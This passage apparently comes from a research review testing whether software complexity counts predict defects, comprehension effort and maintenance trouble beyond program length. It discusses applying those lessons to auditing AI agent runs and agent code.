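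In one of their examples, a run of 15 steps has 14 transitions and 13 distinct actions, so M = 14 − 13 + 2 = 3. In general, a run of S steps with D distinct actions has S − 1 transitions, so M = S − D + 1. For this kind of graph, the cyclomatic number is the number of repeated steps plus one.

For most pairs of agent and model, the measures differed significantly between successful and failed runs, with failed runs longer and more repetitive. Claude Sonnet 4 was the exception. It kept testing its repairs even when they worked, so its successful runs were long too. The measures also tended to rise with the time a human would need for the fix. Liu and colleagues accept that the values alone can't show whether the effort was useful. They tested each measure separately, so their results don't establish whether loops predict failure better than the number of steps does.

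These results probably would not carry over to review effort. In one run, an agent made 183 failed attempts to edit the same file before it reached its cost limit. A reviewer could probably understand that episode in a minute, even though it makes the run look very long when measured in steps.

Otani and colleagues measure the depth (the longest path) and breadth (the number of calls divided by depth) of tool plans. To find out whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees, an agent has to look up Google, look up Instagram, find its parent company and compare the two. That makes four calls, with a depth of 3 and a breadth of 4/3. In a regression on about 3,000 questions, success rates were mostly lower for deeper and broader plans. With GPT-4.1-mini on one set of questions, an increase of one standard deviation in depth roughly halved the odds of a correct answer. The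 plans came from reference solutions, so depth and breadth describe the task and aren't affected by an agent's detours. Because both measures depend on the number of calls, the size of the plan alone could also explain the results.

In *Flow*, Niu, Song and colleagues (2025) use graph measures to choose between plans before a team of agents starts work. Their system selects the plan with the highest average parallelism, which is the same as breadth. It breaks ties with "dependency complexity", the standard deviation of the number of connections per subtask, treating lower as better. They justify favoring lower complexity with a proof that if subtasks fail at random, an added dependency lowers the expected number of completed subtasks.

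The proof supports having fewer edges, but the standard deviation measures how unevenly the edges are spread, and the two can conflict. The paper's own illustration compares two plans for the same four subtasks, one with five dependencies and one with three, and calls the plan with three simpler. By the paper's formula, the plan with five scores 0.50 and the plan with three scores 0.87. Because the tie-break favors the lower score, it would select the plan with more dependencies. A plan in which every subtask is connected to every other would score zero, the best possible score.

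Flow still averaged a 93% success rate over three tasks in the paper's experiments and got the best ratings from 50 human judges. But the judges rated the finished games, slides and websites, and the experiments compared whole systems, so the results are not evidence for the formula.

*Agentic Orchestration and Orchestration of Agents* (Rinderle-Ma, Mangler and colleagues, 2026) makes the proposal closest to auditing. It compares designs that range from an agent left to run freely to agents that a fixed process calls at set points. It calculates M with an unusual convention, counting edges and nodes only on the longest path of the process around the agent and setting P to the number of agents. A lone, free-running agent has no process around it, so the paper reports M = 0 − 0 + 2 = 2. Under the ordinary definition, the agent would itself be a node and M would be 1. The paper's example of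 a design with a fixed process has M = 8 − 7 + 4 = 5, and four of those five points come from its two agents.

They intend M to rise as developers move decisions out of the model and into explicit process steps, so a high value means that more of the logic is written down where a reviewer can see it. They warn that M can only compare designs for the same process.

They measured traceability separately, in ten simulated runs of each design for controlling a room's lighting. They compared the log kept by the agent or process software in charge with the logs of the sensor and lamp services. For sensor checks, the free-running agent's log was off by an average of 35 entries, and the log of an agent with the lighting rules in its prompt was off by 106. When the process software kept the log, there was no discrepancy. The two designs with the lowest M left the least reliable records because they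 relied on a model to write its own log. A company that treated a high M as a warning sign would have picked one of those two as the easiest to audit.

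## Did code complexity counts predict defects better than program length did?

Researchers tested counts like these on ordinary program code decades before anyone applied them to agents. They usually computed a count for each part of a program and compared it with the number of defects (mistakes in the code) later found there. Many counts did well on this test, but far fewer did once researchers accounted for each part's length. Studies of agent runs could easily go wrong in the same way, since every recorded tool call, retrieval or handoff also makes the trace longer.

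### What the early measures counted

Thomas McCabe proposed the cyclomatic number M in 1976. For a program, M is one more than the number of yes-or-no decisions. Tremblay and Petrillo (2020), in *The Cross Cyclomatic Complexity*, quote McCabe's aim, which was to "identify software modules that will be difficult to test or maintain". (A module is a separate part of a program, such as a file.) M relates directly to testing, because M tests are enough to take every branch at least once. It relates less closely to maintenance because it gives every decision the same weight. For example, a test inside two nested loops scores 4, the same as a flat list of four alternatives.

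Maurice Halstead's *Elements of Software Science* (1977) counts a program's operators (symbols that do something, such as + or =) and operands (the things they act on). If a program has N of these in total and n different ones, its volume is V = N log₂ n. The line "total = price + tax" has two operators and three operands, all different, so V = 5 × log₂ 5, or about 11.6. Halstead combined volume with a measure of difficulty and expected the results to predict how long a program takes to write and how many errors it contains. Volume is roughly proportional to N, so it is close to a measure of program length.

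In 1994, Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer published six counts for object-oriented programs, which consist of classes. A class bundles data with the methods (short named pieces of code) that work on it.

| Count | What it counts for one class |
|---|---|
| WMC | its methods, sometimes weighted by their cyclomatic numbers |
| DIT | levels above it in the inheritance tree, through which classes take over code from other classes |
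| NOC | classes that inherit from it |
| CBO | other classes that it uses or that use it |
| RFC | its own methods plus the methods they call directly |
| LCOM | pairs of methods with no data in common, minus pairs that share some (never below zero) |

CBO and RFC measure coupling, or how much a class depends on other classes. According to *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999), the theory behind such counts is that a tangled structure makes code harder to think about, which leads people to make more mistakes.

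Martin Shepperd argued in *A Critique of Cyclomatic Complexity as a Software Metric* (1988) that cyclomatic complexity had weak theoretical foundations and that the published evidence didn't support using it even as a rough practical guide. He concluded that for a large class of software it was just a proxy for the number of lines of code, which often predicted better.

### How length can create a correlation

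Longer modules tend to have more decisions, more operators and more links to other modules. They also have more places where a programmer can make a mistake. Because of this size confound, a count of any of these features can rise and fall with defects even if the feature itself does no harm.

El Emam and colleagues illustrate it with invented figures for 220 classes, half of them highly coupled:

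| Classes | Faulty, if highly coupled | Faulty, if loosely coupled |
|---|---|---|
| All 220 | 91 of 110 (83%) | 19 of 110 (17%) |
| The 110 large ones | 90 of 99 (91%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| The 110 small ones | 1 of 11 (9%) | 9 of 99 (9%) |

Coupling makes no difference to how often classes are faulty among either large or small classes. Highly coupled classes look much more fault-prone in the top row because 99 of the 110 are large, and large classes are usually faulty.

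Real counts and lengths vary continuously, so researchers often use a partial correlation instead of splitting the data into groups. It measures the association between a count (c) and defects (d) that remains after removing the part explained by length (l):

r(cd, given l) = (r_cd − r_cl × r_dl) / √((1 − r_cl²) × (1 − r_dl²))

Here r_cd is the ordinary correlation between the count and defects, r_cl is the correlation between the count and length, and r_dl is the correlation between defects and length. The product r_cl × r_dl is the correlation that the count and defects would have if length were their only connection. The formula subtracts this product from the observed correlation, and the denominator adjusts for how much variation remains after accounting for length. A few modules are usually much longer than the rest, so *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*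 uses the logarithm of length.

Suppose a count correlates 0.50 with defects and 0.90 with length, and length correlates 0.55 with defects. Length alone would produce a correlation of 0.90 × 0.55 = 0.495 between the count and defects, which leaves 0.005. Dividing that by √(0.19 × 0.6975), or about 0.364, gives a partial correlation of about 0.01. The count therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction that already uses length, even though its own correlation with defects is nearly as high as length's.

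Small errors matter a lot when a count correlates this closely with length. If the count had correlated 0.55 with defects instead of 0.50, the partial correlation would have been 0.15. Chance could easily produce a difference of 0.05 in a study of about a hundred modules, so a single small study can't show that such a count is worthless.

### The object-oriented counts with length held fixed

In a 2001 journal article, El Emam and colleagues applied this reasoning to 174 classes from a telecommunications framework written in C++. Users had reported failures that the developers traced to 192 faults in 70 of the classes. For each count, the researchers fitted one statistical model with the count alone and another that also included the number of lines. The odds of a fault are the probability that a class has one divided by the probability that it doesn't. The last two columns give the factor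 by which the odds are multiplied when the count rises by one standard deviation, so 1 means no association.

| Count | Correlation with length | Count alone | With length in the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods a class adds to those it inherits | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Tested alone, each of the five counts was associated with higher odds of a fault, though the evidence for LCOM was borderline. When length was added to the model, none of the five had a statistically significant association with faults, but length did, with odds ratios between 1.86 and 2.80. DIT had shown no association even before length was added, and too few classes had subclasses to test NOC.

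WMC and RFC overlap with length so much that 174 classes may not be enough to separate their effects from that of length. That overlap doesn't explain the result for CBO, which correlates only 0.46 with length and still lost nearly all of its apparent effect. The researchers also accounted for who wrote each class, using the 159 classes where they knew the programmer, and reached the same conclusions, so differences between programmers don't explain the results either.

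However, this result came from one system, and El Emam and colleagues say that other data could give different results. They had already found an example when they reanalysed another group's data on 32 classes. Several counts taken from early designs, such as the number of states a class can be in, were still associated with more defects after they controlled for length.

The problem extends well beyond these six counts. Researchers have proposed hundreds of measures, and most correlate with size, as Lalouche (2017) noted in a doctoral seminar. In *On the Correlation Between Size and Metric Validity* (2017), Joseph Gil and Gal Lalouche examined 26 measures, including the Chidamber–Kemerer set, and found that the more closely a measure followed size, the better it predicted outcomes such as bugs. In the most extreme case, correlation with size accounted for 97% of the variation in the measures'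 predictive power. When they removed the effect of size, the measures tended to lose that power. El Emam and colleagues had noticed the same tendency in an earlier study's results for 18 coupling measures.

### Ranking modules by length

A manager choosing which modules to inspect can compare predictions without knowing what causes defects. Many researchers have built predictors that learn from the defects in some projects and rank the modules of another. *How Far We Have Progressed in the Journey?* (Zhou and colleagues, 2018) compared these predictors with ManualDown, a rule that treats longer modules as more likely to be defective and needs no training data. ManualDown did as well as or better than most of the published predictors. *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* reports that the comparison covered 72 studies.

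Zhou and colleagues used the same public datasets as the original studies, but they copied the predictors' scores from those studies instead of running the predictors themselves. In *Revisiting Supervised and Unsupervised Methods for Effort-Aware Cross-Project Defect Prediction*, Ni, Xia and colleagues therefore ran four leading predictors and the length rules under identical conditions on 82 projects. ManualDown still beat the existing predictors in most cases on the ordinary measures of accuracy, but it raised more false alarms and required reading much more code.

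Long modules take longer to inspect. Suppose a reviewer has time to read 1,000 lines. One module of that length might contain three defects, while ten modules of 100 lines might contain five in total. Under ManualDown, the reviewer would start with the long module. Someone choosing which agent runs to inspect could have the same problem, because the longest runs may contain the most faults per run but not per hour of reading.

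Ni and colleagues also built a predictor that ranks modules by their estimated probability of being defective, divided by the number of lines when inspection time is limited and multiplied by it when time isn't limited. It matched or beat ManualDown in most cases, and when inspection time was limited, it clearly beat the opposite rule of starting with the shortest modules. So a trained predictor can improve on length alone, although this one still uses length in its ranking.

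### Confounder or mediator?

William Evanco objected to controlling for length. His objection concerns the difference between a confounder, which is a separate cause of both the complexity count and the defects, and a mediator, which is a step through which the count has its effect.

| Role of length | Direction of causes | What controlling for length removes |
|---|---|---|
| Confounder | count ← length → defects | a misleading association |
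| Mediator | count → length → defects | a real effect that works through length |

Suppose a programmer adds four methods to a class, and the new lines contain two mistakes. Adding the methods led to the mistakes by making the class longer. A study that holds length fixed would compare this class with equally long classes that have fewer, longer methods, and might well find no difference in defects. That finding would be correct for classes of equal length, but it wouldn't show that adding methods is harmless.

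In *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, Evanco (2003) objects that a confounder has to come before the thing it distorts, but developers can calculate many object-oriented counts from a design, before there are any lines of code to count. Evanco adds that including length alongside the other counts in a defect model can make the model internally inconsistent.

Something can have an effect before anyone can measure it, which weakens the point about timing. A complicated requirement, for example, can lead to both more links between classes and more code. *Examining the Potentially Confounding Effect of Class Size* (Zhou, Leung and Xu, 2009) also used size measures that are available at the design stage. It studied how the counts were associated with how prone classes were to change in Eclipse, a programming tool. Even with these early measures, size generally inflated the associations,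 and for many counts it explained them entirely.

Correlations alone can't show which diagram is right, because the calculation is the same for both. El Emam and colleagues described their procedure as a test for a confounder. Tahir, Bennin and colleagues (2021), in *Does class size matter?*, point out that it closely resembles a standard test for a mediator. They ran a more modern test for mediation on 23 Java systems with 11,444 classes, repeating the calculation on 5,000 random resamples of the data. CBO was the only one of seven measures whose association with defects was partly mediated by length in most systems. The results for the others varied from system to system.

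This is a good reason not to generalise from El Emam's single system. But Tahir and colleagues' test assumes that the count affects length, so it can't show that it does. They also looked at whether length changes the strength of a count's association with defects, which is called moderation. They found signs of it mainly for the number of other classes that a class refers to.

How much the dispute matters depends on the count's purpose. If a complexity count adds no information beyond program length, it is redundant for predicting which modules contain defects, whichever way the causes run. But dismissing the count can be a mistake when deciding how to write software, because a practice that makes code longer and therefore more faulty is still worth avoiding. Similarly, if extra handoffs make agent runs harder to review only by making them longer, a reviewer doesn't need to count the handoffs,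 but a developer may still want fewer of them.

### Evidence in favour of the counts

Some claims that complexity merely measures length were exaggerated. In *Empirical Analysis of the Relationship Between CC and SLOC in a Large Corpus of Java Methods and C Functions* (2016), Davy Landman, Alexander Serebrenik and Jurgen Vinju measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions. They found only a moderate linear correlation between cyclomatic complexity and length. Long methods varied widely in complexity because some contain many decisions and others are long lists of simple instructions. The correlation was stronger when they summed both measures over larger units of code, which helps explain why earlier studies reported such a close relationship.

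Tremblay and Petrillo take this finding as a reason not to measure complexity by length alone. The finding does leave more room for M to be useful. In the invented case above, lowering the correlation between the count and length from 0.90 to 0.70 raises the partial correlation from 0.01 to 0.19. But Landman and colleagues didn't test whether M predicts defects, and a count can differ from length without helping to predict defects.

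Security researchers have had some success with complexity counts. In *Evaluating Complexity, Code Churn, and Developer Activity Metrics as Indicators of Software Vulnerabilities* (2011), Yonghee Shin, Andrew Meneely and colleagues combined these counts with records of past code changes and who made them. For the Firefox browser and the Linux kernel, their models found more than 80% of the files known to contain vulnerabilities, while falsely flagging fewer than 25% of the others. Compared with choosing files at random, the models would have cut the number of files to inspect by more than 71%. But they would have cut the number of lines to inspect by only a little over 28%, so the flagged files must have been much longer than average.

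Blessing, Specter and Weitzner (2021) studied vulnerabilities in cryptographic software in *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto*. They argue that complexity endangers security, but most of their evidence concerns program length. They compared four releases of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, and counted the lines each one added and the vulnerabilities it introduced. The average cyclomatic number stayed between 6.7 and 6.9, so it could hardly explain why one release introduced 12 vulnerabilities and another 33. They report a rank correlation of 0.8 between lines added and vulnerabilities, but the correlation calculated from their printed figures is 0.4. Either way, four releases are too few to support a conclusion.

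Their comparison with two offshoots of OpenSSL is more informative. After the discovery of a severe vulnerability in 2014, two teams copied the library and deleted much of it. LibreSSL removed 22% of the code and avoided 15 of 59 vulnerabilities that people later found in OpenSSL. BoringSSL removed 70% and avoided 24 of them. Deleting code clearly helped, but BoringSSL removed about three times as much as LibreSSL and avoided only 1.6 times as many vulnerabilities. The teams chose what to delete, often starting with outdated features, so the deleted code may not have been typical of the rest.

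### What still predicted trouble

Length has been the most consistent predictor of defects. Chowdhury, Uddin and Holmes (2022), in *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java*, followed about 521,000 methods in 49 projects. They counted changes and bug fixes only from each method's first two years, because older methods have had more time to accumulate them. Longer methods needed more of both in all 49 projects, though length correlated less strongly with bug fixes than with changes.

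Even so, length leaves most of the variation in defects unexplained. In five well-known open-source systems that Tahir and colleagues examined, the rank correlation between a class's length and its number of defects ranged from 0.13 to 0.42. Most of the other counts had similar correlations, so the main advantage of length is that it is easier to measure.

In *Predicting Fault Incidence Using Software Change History* (2000), Todd Graves, Alan Karr and colleagues studied a very large, long-lived system and found that the number of past changes to a module predicted its faults better than its length did. Their best model added up a module's past changes and gave the most weight to large, recent ones. It could make quite different predictions for two modules with identical code, even though their structural counts would be the same.

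The evidence on coupling is mixed. CBO and RFC lost their associations with faults in El Emam's data, but in *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, RFC had a partial correlation of 0.30 with maintenance trouble after controlling for length, versus 0.06 for the cyclomatic number. Some of the disagreement may come from measuring different outcomes, since faults that users notice differ from repairs in a project's history.

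Weak testing may account for more of it. *Qualities of Quality* (Champion, Khatri and Hill, 2021) examined 75 reviews of research on software quality and found widespread doubts about whether common measures are valid. One of those reviews covered 15 studies that predicted how easy software would be to maintain, and only four of them used a technique such as testing the model on data it wasn't fitted to.

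## Did complexity counts predict how hard code and process diagrams are to understand?

Defect counts are a poor stand-in for auditing because they depend on how careful the programmer was, how thorough the testing was and whether users reported problems. Comprehension experiments, in which people read code and answer questions with known answers, come closer. The readers have the information they need in the code or can look it up, so the experiments measure something like review effort without the complication of insufficient records.

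### An experiment with 121 measures

*Automatically Assessing Code Understandability* (Scalabrino, Bavota and colleagues, 2019) reports one of the most thorough of these experiments, with 63 students and professional developers. Each received up to eight of 50 Java methods from ten existing systems, which produced 444 readings, about nine per method. Participants could open related code and search the web, as they would at work. Those who then clicked "I understood the method" could no longer see it and answered three questions, one each about a name, a call to another part of the same program and the use of an outside component.

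The researchers derived six outcomes from the clicks, times and answers. One combines accuracy with speed as A × (1 − t/t_max), where A is the share of correct answers, t is the reader's time and t_max is the longest time anyone took on that method. Someone who answers all three questions correctly in two-thirds of the maximum time scores 1 × 1/3 = 0.33. Someone who gets two right in half the maximum time also scores 0.33, though a company hiring auditors might strongly prefer the first person. Another outcome, which the researchers call deceptiveness, records when readers say they understood the code and then fail the questions, which in an audit would mean a confident wrong verdict.

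One study tested 121 measures, including lines of code, the cyclomatic number, the quality of the documentation and the reader's experience. No single measure captured how understandable the code was. Models that combined several measures did better, but not well enough for practical use.

All the methods had between 30 and 70 lines, so the experiment was a weak test of whether length predicts how hard code is to understand. It tested structure more fairly, because Scalabrino and colleagues chose methods that differed as much as possible on the study's measures.

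### A count designed for readers

In 2017 SonarSource, which makes tools for checking code, introduced a count called Cognitive Complexity, meant to reflect how people read code. It adds 1 for each break in the straight-line flow, such as a loop or a condition, and another 1 for each level of nesting around it. Two nested loops with a condition inside score 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, while a flat list of four alternatives can score as little as 1, although both have a cyclomatic number of 4.

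Muñoz Barón, Wyrich and Wagner tested the Cognitive Complexity count in *An Empirical Validation of Cognitive Complexity as a Measure of Source Code Understandability* (2020), using data from ten earlier experiments with 427 pieces of code and about 24,000 human evaluations. They correlated the count with each outcome in each experiment and then combined the results.

| Outcome | Experiments | Combined correlation | Range |
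|---|---|---|---|
| Time taken | 9 | 0.54 | −0.03 to 0.94 |
| Correct answers | 6 | −0.13 | −0.52 to 0.57 |
| Readers' ratings of how easy the code was | 4 | −0.29 | −0.57 to −0.04 |
| Brain activity (three regions) | 1 | 0.00 | −0.20 to 0.20 |

Code with a higher complexity count took longer to read, but people were hardly any worse at answering questions about it. Muñoz Barón and colleagues suggest that readers made up for the difficulty by spending more time. If so, a company could use such a count to estimate how long reviews will take, but the count would be much less useful for predicting which reviews will reach the wrong conclusion.

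The meta-analysis's correlation of 0.54 is far higher than any in Scalabrino's experiment, where, according to Muñoz Barón and colleagues, only one of the 121 measures had even a weak correlation with time, of 0.11. Averaging probably explains part of the gap. Scalabrino and colleagues compared the measures with individual readings, whereas the meta-analysis first averaged the results from all readers of each piece of code. If differences between methods explain 10% of the variation in individual reading times, a count that captures those differences perfectly has a correlation of √0.1, or 0.32, with individual times. Averaging nine readers per method cuts the rest of the variation to a ninth and raises the correlation to √(0.1/0.2), or 0.71. The higher figure is relevant to planning a team's workload over many reviews, and the lower one to estimating how long one reviewer will need for one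 run.

The meta-analysis also didn't control for code length, so length may explain some of the 0.54 correlation. Most of the code was simple. SonarSource's tool flags a function as too complex when it scores above 15, and only two of the ten experiments included code that scored that high.

### Readers in a brain scanner

Norman Peitek and four colleagues scanned 19 students' brains with functional MRI, which tracks blood flow, while the students worked out what 16 short Java programs would print (*Program Comprehension and Code Complexity Metrics*, 2021). The students had up to 60 seconds for each program. The programs had 12 to 26 lines and gave few clues to their purpose, so the students had to read them line by line. They solved 72% of the tasks, in 32 seconds on average. Afterwards they sorted the programs into piles by difficulty.

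*A Neuro-Cognitive Perspective of Program Comprehension* (Peitek, 2022) gives the full results. The figures below are rank correlations. The last column is based on a brain region that is active when the mind wanders and becomes less active as people concentrate.

| Measure | Correct answers | Time | Rated difficulty | Concentration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | −0.46 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
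| Vocabulary (Halstead) | −0.45 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.42 |
| Branching (cyclomatic number) | −0.09 | 0.06 | −0.07 | −0.04 |
| Data dependencies | −0.41 | 0.26 | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| Participants' own rating | −0.77 | 0.34 | – | 0.69 |

Here the counts were more closely related to correct answers than to time taken, the reverse of the pattern in the meta-analysis. The time limit may explain this, because people who can't spend longer on a hard program make more mistakes instead. The same could happen to reviewers with a deadline.

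The cyclomatic number did not help predict any of the outcomes, and two 17-line programs suggest why. One averages a list of numbers and has a cyclomatic number of 3. Participants took 49 seconds on average, and only 47% got it right. The other classifies hurricanes and has a cyclomatic number of 7, yet everybody got it right, in an average of 21.5 seconds. Peitek notes that participants could skip the remaining conditions in the hurricane program once they had found the one that applied. The cyclomatic number reflects every route through a program, including those participants did not need to answer the question.

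Data dependencies, the links between where a program sets a value and where it uses it, looked more promising than branches, but they also rose with program length. When length is held fixed by applying the partial correlation formula to Peitek's figures, their correlation with correct answers weakens from −0.41 to −0.19, while that of vocabulary weakens only from −0.45 to −0.36. With 16 programs, both estimates are very imprecise, as are those for the 37 further measures that Peitek explored. Some of those measures correlated fairly strongly with activity in one brain region or another, but with that many comparisons, a few strong correlations will turn up by chance.

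Participants' own ratings predicted difficulty better than any of the counts, but participants gave them after the attempt, when they knew how much they had struggled. Such ratings can't help anyone choose which run to review, though they might help a manager decide which finished reviews a second person should repeat.

Other experiments with brain measurements had similar results. In *Can EEG Be Adopted as a Neuroscience Reference for Assessing Software Programmers' Cognitive Load?*, electrical readings from the scalps of 26 programmers agreed with their own reports of effort, but both differed considerably from the complexity counts for some programs. Hao, Hijazi and colleagues (2023) report in *On the accuracy of code complexity metrics* that perceived difficulty often didn't rise steadily with the cyclomatic number or with SonarSource's measure. In *NRevisit* (2025), how often a programmer's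 eyes returned to the same region of the code tracked mental effort closely, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.99 with scalp readings. This is a simple way for an experimenter to measure effort, but it requires somebody to read the code first.

### How hard code looks

Esposito, Janes and colleagues (2023), in *Early Career Developers' Perceptions of Code Understandability*, relied only on ratings, asking 216 developers with up to four years' experience to judge 12 Java classes on a five-point scale from very hard to very easy. Rated ease correlated at −0.38 with the cyclomatic number and −0.33 with Cognitive Complexity, so Cognitive Complexity did slightly worse than the older count it was meant to improve on. Developers mostly found classes with low counts easy, but their ratings of classes with high counts varied widely.

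Three of the classes show how the two counts can mislead:

| Class | Cyclomatic number | Cognitive Complexity | Rated easy or very easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| C3 | 113 | 36 | 19% |
| C7 | 110 | 0 | 42% |
| C10 | 6 | 0 | 67% |

C7 probably consists of about a hundred short methods without branches. Each such method adds 1 to the cyclomatic number and nothing to Cognitive Complexity. The cyclomatic number makes C7 look as hard as C3, and Cognitive Complexity makes it look as easy as C10, but the developers placed it in between. For a class like C7, the cyclomatic number effectively measures size, which may be why it had a slight advantage.

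The developers also said whether each class had a design or style problem. The researchers had agreed beforehand that ten of the classes did. For the six flawed classes with the highest cyclomatic numbers, 60% to 75% of respondents reported a problem, compared with 28% to 46% for the other four. The problems in the simpler classes were mostly minor, so the difference doesn't show that complexity makes flaws easier to spot. But people can find code easy to read and still miss what is wrong with it, and the same presumably applies to a short, tidy trace.

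Results also depend on what the reader has to do with the code. Muñoz Barón and colleagues describe a study by Kasto and Whalley of students' answers in a beginners' programming exam. The cyclomatic number and the depth of nesting were related to marks on questions that asked for a program's output, but not on questions that asked for an explanation of the program in plain English. Even this pattern isn't reliable, because Peitek's participants also had to work out the output, and the cyclomatic number didn't predict difficulty there. An auditor has to do both kinds of task, such as following the run to find which step sent an email and explaining whether a summary preserved the policy.

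Lavazza (2023) concludes that acceptable predictions of understandability will probably need measures of the development process, perhaps together with new measures of the code.

### Boxes and arrows

Business process diagrams look more like agent pipelines than Java code does. Boxes represent tasks, such as checking an invoice, and arrows show their order. Connectors mark where the flow splits or merges. A parallel split starts all its branches, and an exclusive split starts only one.

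A common measure, control-flow complexity, adds 1 for every parallel split and k for every exclusive split with k branches. Its inventor meant it to estimate the mental load of reading the diagram. If the refund assistant ran its three lookups in parallel and then either paid or refused, its design would score 3, with 1 for the parallel split and 2 for the exclusive split.

*Mind the Gap* (Schalk and Polyvyanyy, 2025) summarises earlier research on measures of process diagram complexity. Mendling showed that complex diagrams are more likely to contain errors, and that these errors can be predicted with measures that include a diagram's size, its depth of nesting and the average number of arrows at its connectors. Reijers and colleagues found that measures that penalise connectors best predicted how well people understood a diagram, but that personal factors such as experience had a larger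 effect than the diagram's structure.

Branching helped predict how hard diagrams were to understand, even though the cyclomatic number, which also measures branching, was a poor predictor for code. The difference may come from the questions readers were asked. To say whether two tasks can ever occur in the same case, a reader has to consider every route through the diagram, but to predict a program's output for one input, they only have to follow one route.

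Peitek found a similar effect of experience in data from an earlier brain-scanning experiment. Participants who knew Java well showed less activity in several brain regions while reading it, but general programming experience made little difference. The sample was small and the participants were similar to one another. If the result holds for audits, familiarity with a particular pipeline will matter more than years spent reviewing software, and any experiment on traces needs to record both.

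### From a log to a diagram

Software can also draw a process diagram from an event log, which lists the events of each past case in order, much like a set of agent traces. A company with a thousand runs might want such a diagram as an overview, and it would help to know from the log whether the diagram will be readable.

The total number of events is a bad guide to how complex the diagram is. If the refund assistant takes the same eight steps in a thousand runs, the log has 8,000 events, but the diagram is a single chain with a cyclomatic number of 1. If there are only two runs, and one does the three lookups in the opposite order, the log has just 16 events. But drawing an arrow wherever one step directly follows another gives 8 steps and 11 arrows, so the cyclomatic number is 11 − 8 + 2 = 5.

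Schalk and Polyvyanyy describe a statistical study in which Augusto and colleagues found that variety matters more. Only two of the existing log measures they tested were good predictors: the number of different event names and the average number of edits needed to turn one case into another.

Schalk and Polyvyanyy looked for a guarantee that a more complex log always produces a more complex diagram, which would be stronger than a correlation. They examined 18 measures of logs, 17 measures of diagrams and five methods of drawing a diagram from a log. They could establish the diagram's complexity from a log measure only for the "flower model", a crude diagram that allows the recorded tasks in any order. This doesn't contradict Augusto's result, since a tendency can hold for most logs and fail for some. But it means that measuring the log alone isn't enough to certify that an overview diagram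 is simple.

### From code and diagrams to agent traces

The most useful lesson for agent traces is that experimenters should record both the reviewer's time and accuracy. Difficulty can show up in one measure and not the other, and a time limit can make it appear as errors instead of extra reading time. Because readers differ widely, an experiment also needs many reviewers, each of whom should preferably read both simple and complex runs.

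The results on branching are harder to transfer. The findings on connectors may well apply to a pipeline's design and to a diagram that merges many runs, because both contain choices. But a trace records a single path, so its reader is more like Peitek's participants, who needed only the branch that applied. Data dependencies would be more natural to count, if traces recorded them.

Scale is another obstacle. Peitek's longest program had 26 lines. Reviewers don't read a long agent run line by line, so their skill at searching and skimming matters, and these experiments barely tested it.

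Complexity and readability measures can disagree when the programming style changes. Holst and Dobslaw (2021), in *On the Importance and Shortcomings of Code Readability Metrics*, rewrote parts of an open-source program so that data flowed through chains of ready-made operations. The cyclomatic number fell, which should mean simpler code, but two formulas fitted to people's ratings of conventional code scored the new version as less readable. Holst and Dobslaw didn't test human readers, but they cite an experiment in which students understood programs in the new style better than conventional ones. The formulas may have misjudged the new style because they weren't fitted to it, and agent traces differ from conventional code much more than that style does.

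Most of a trace is ordinary language, whose meaning is less fixed than that of code. A reader who knows Java knows what a loop does every time the program runs. A summary step may keep an approval clause in one run and drop it in the next, and every count discussed here could still be the same for both runs.

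## Do counts from an agent's code and prompts predict maintenance trouble?

In *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications*, Xu, Li and colleagues applied the old test of complexity counts against code length to AI agents. They computed 52 metrics from the code and prompts of open-source agents and found that ten were associated with a troubled commit history after controlling for code length. (A commit is a saved set of changes to a program, stored with its date, author and a short message.) The study doesn't cover agent runs or audits, but it is probably the closest anyone has come to testing structural counts for agents against length.

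### What the study measured

The unit of analysis is a component, a piece of code (usually a class) that connects a prompt to the tools a model may use. In the refund assistant, one component would consist of the second model's instructions, its payment and email tools, and the code that runs them.

Xu and colleagues extracted 406 components from popular GitHub repositories. They dropped 138 near-empty configuration stubs, all components under 50 lines, and a few extraction errors, and they kept at most 20 components per repository. That left 118 components from 18 repositories, with a median length of 200 lines. They also excluded frameworks that define agents purely as graphs, although links between steps would be easiest to count in those designs.

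Eleven of the metrics are traditional, such as McCabe's and Halstead's. Xu and colleagues proposed the other 41, basing many of the code metrics on *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), a comparison of the source code of 13 coding agents. Their running example is RoleZero, a 439-line component of the MetaGPT framework. Its code calls a model in 12 places and uses 45 attributes (named values that an object stores), four of which have names that suggest memory, such as "memory" or "context". Its 15 prompt templates contain 26 instructions, and seven of these are conditional, meaning they contain a word like "if", "when" or "unless".

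Three outcomes for each component came from the commit history: how many of its elements developers had fixed at least twice, in how many calendar months they had changed it, and how many different people had changed it. A metric passed if its partial correlation with each of the three outcomes was statistically significant. With 118 components, this requires a correlation of about 0.18.

| Metrics that passed | Repeated fixes | Active months | Authors | Average |
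|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory attributes | 0.45 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Places that call a model | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| Attributes used outside the set-up code | 0.48 | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| RFC (own methods plus those called) | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| Slots where code inserts values into prompts | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Share of instructions that are conditional | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
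| Halstead's total of operators and operands | 0.35 | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Halstead's volume | 0.34 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Prompt templates | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| Instructions with compound conditions | 0.23 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.22 |

### The counts closest to steps in a run

Several of the metrics that failed are closer to the steps of a run than most of those that passed.

| Metrics that failed | Nearest count in a run | Repeated fixes | Active months | Authors | Average |
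|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retry patterns | retries | 0.18 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.07 |
| McCabe's cyclomatic number | branches | 0.19 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
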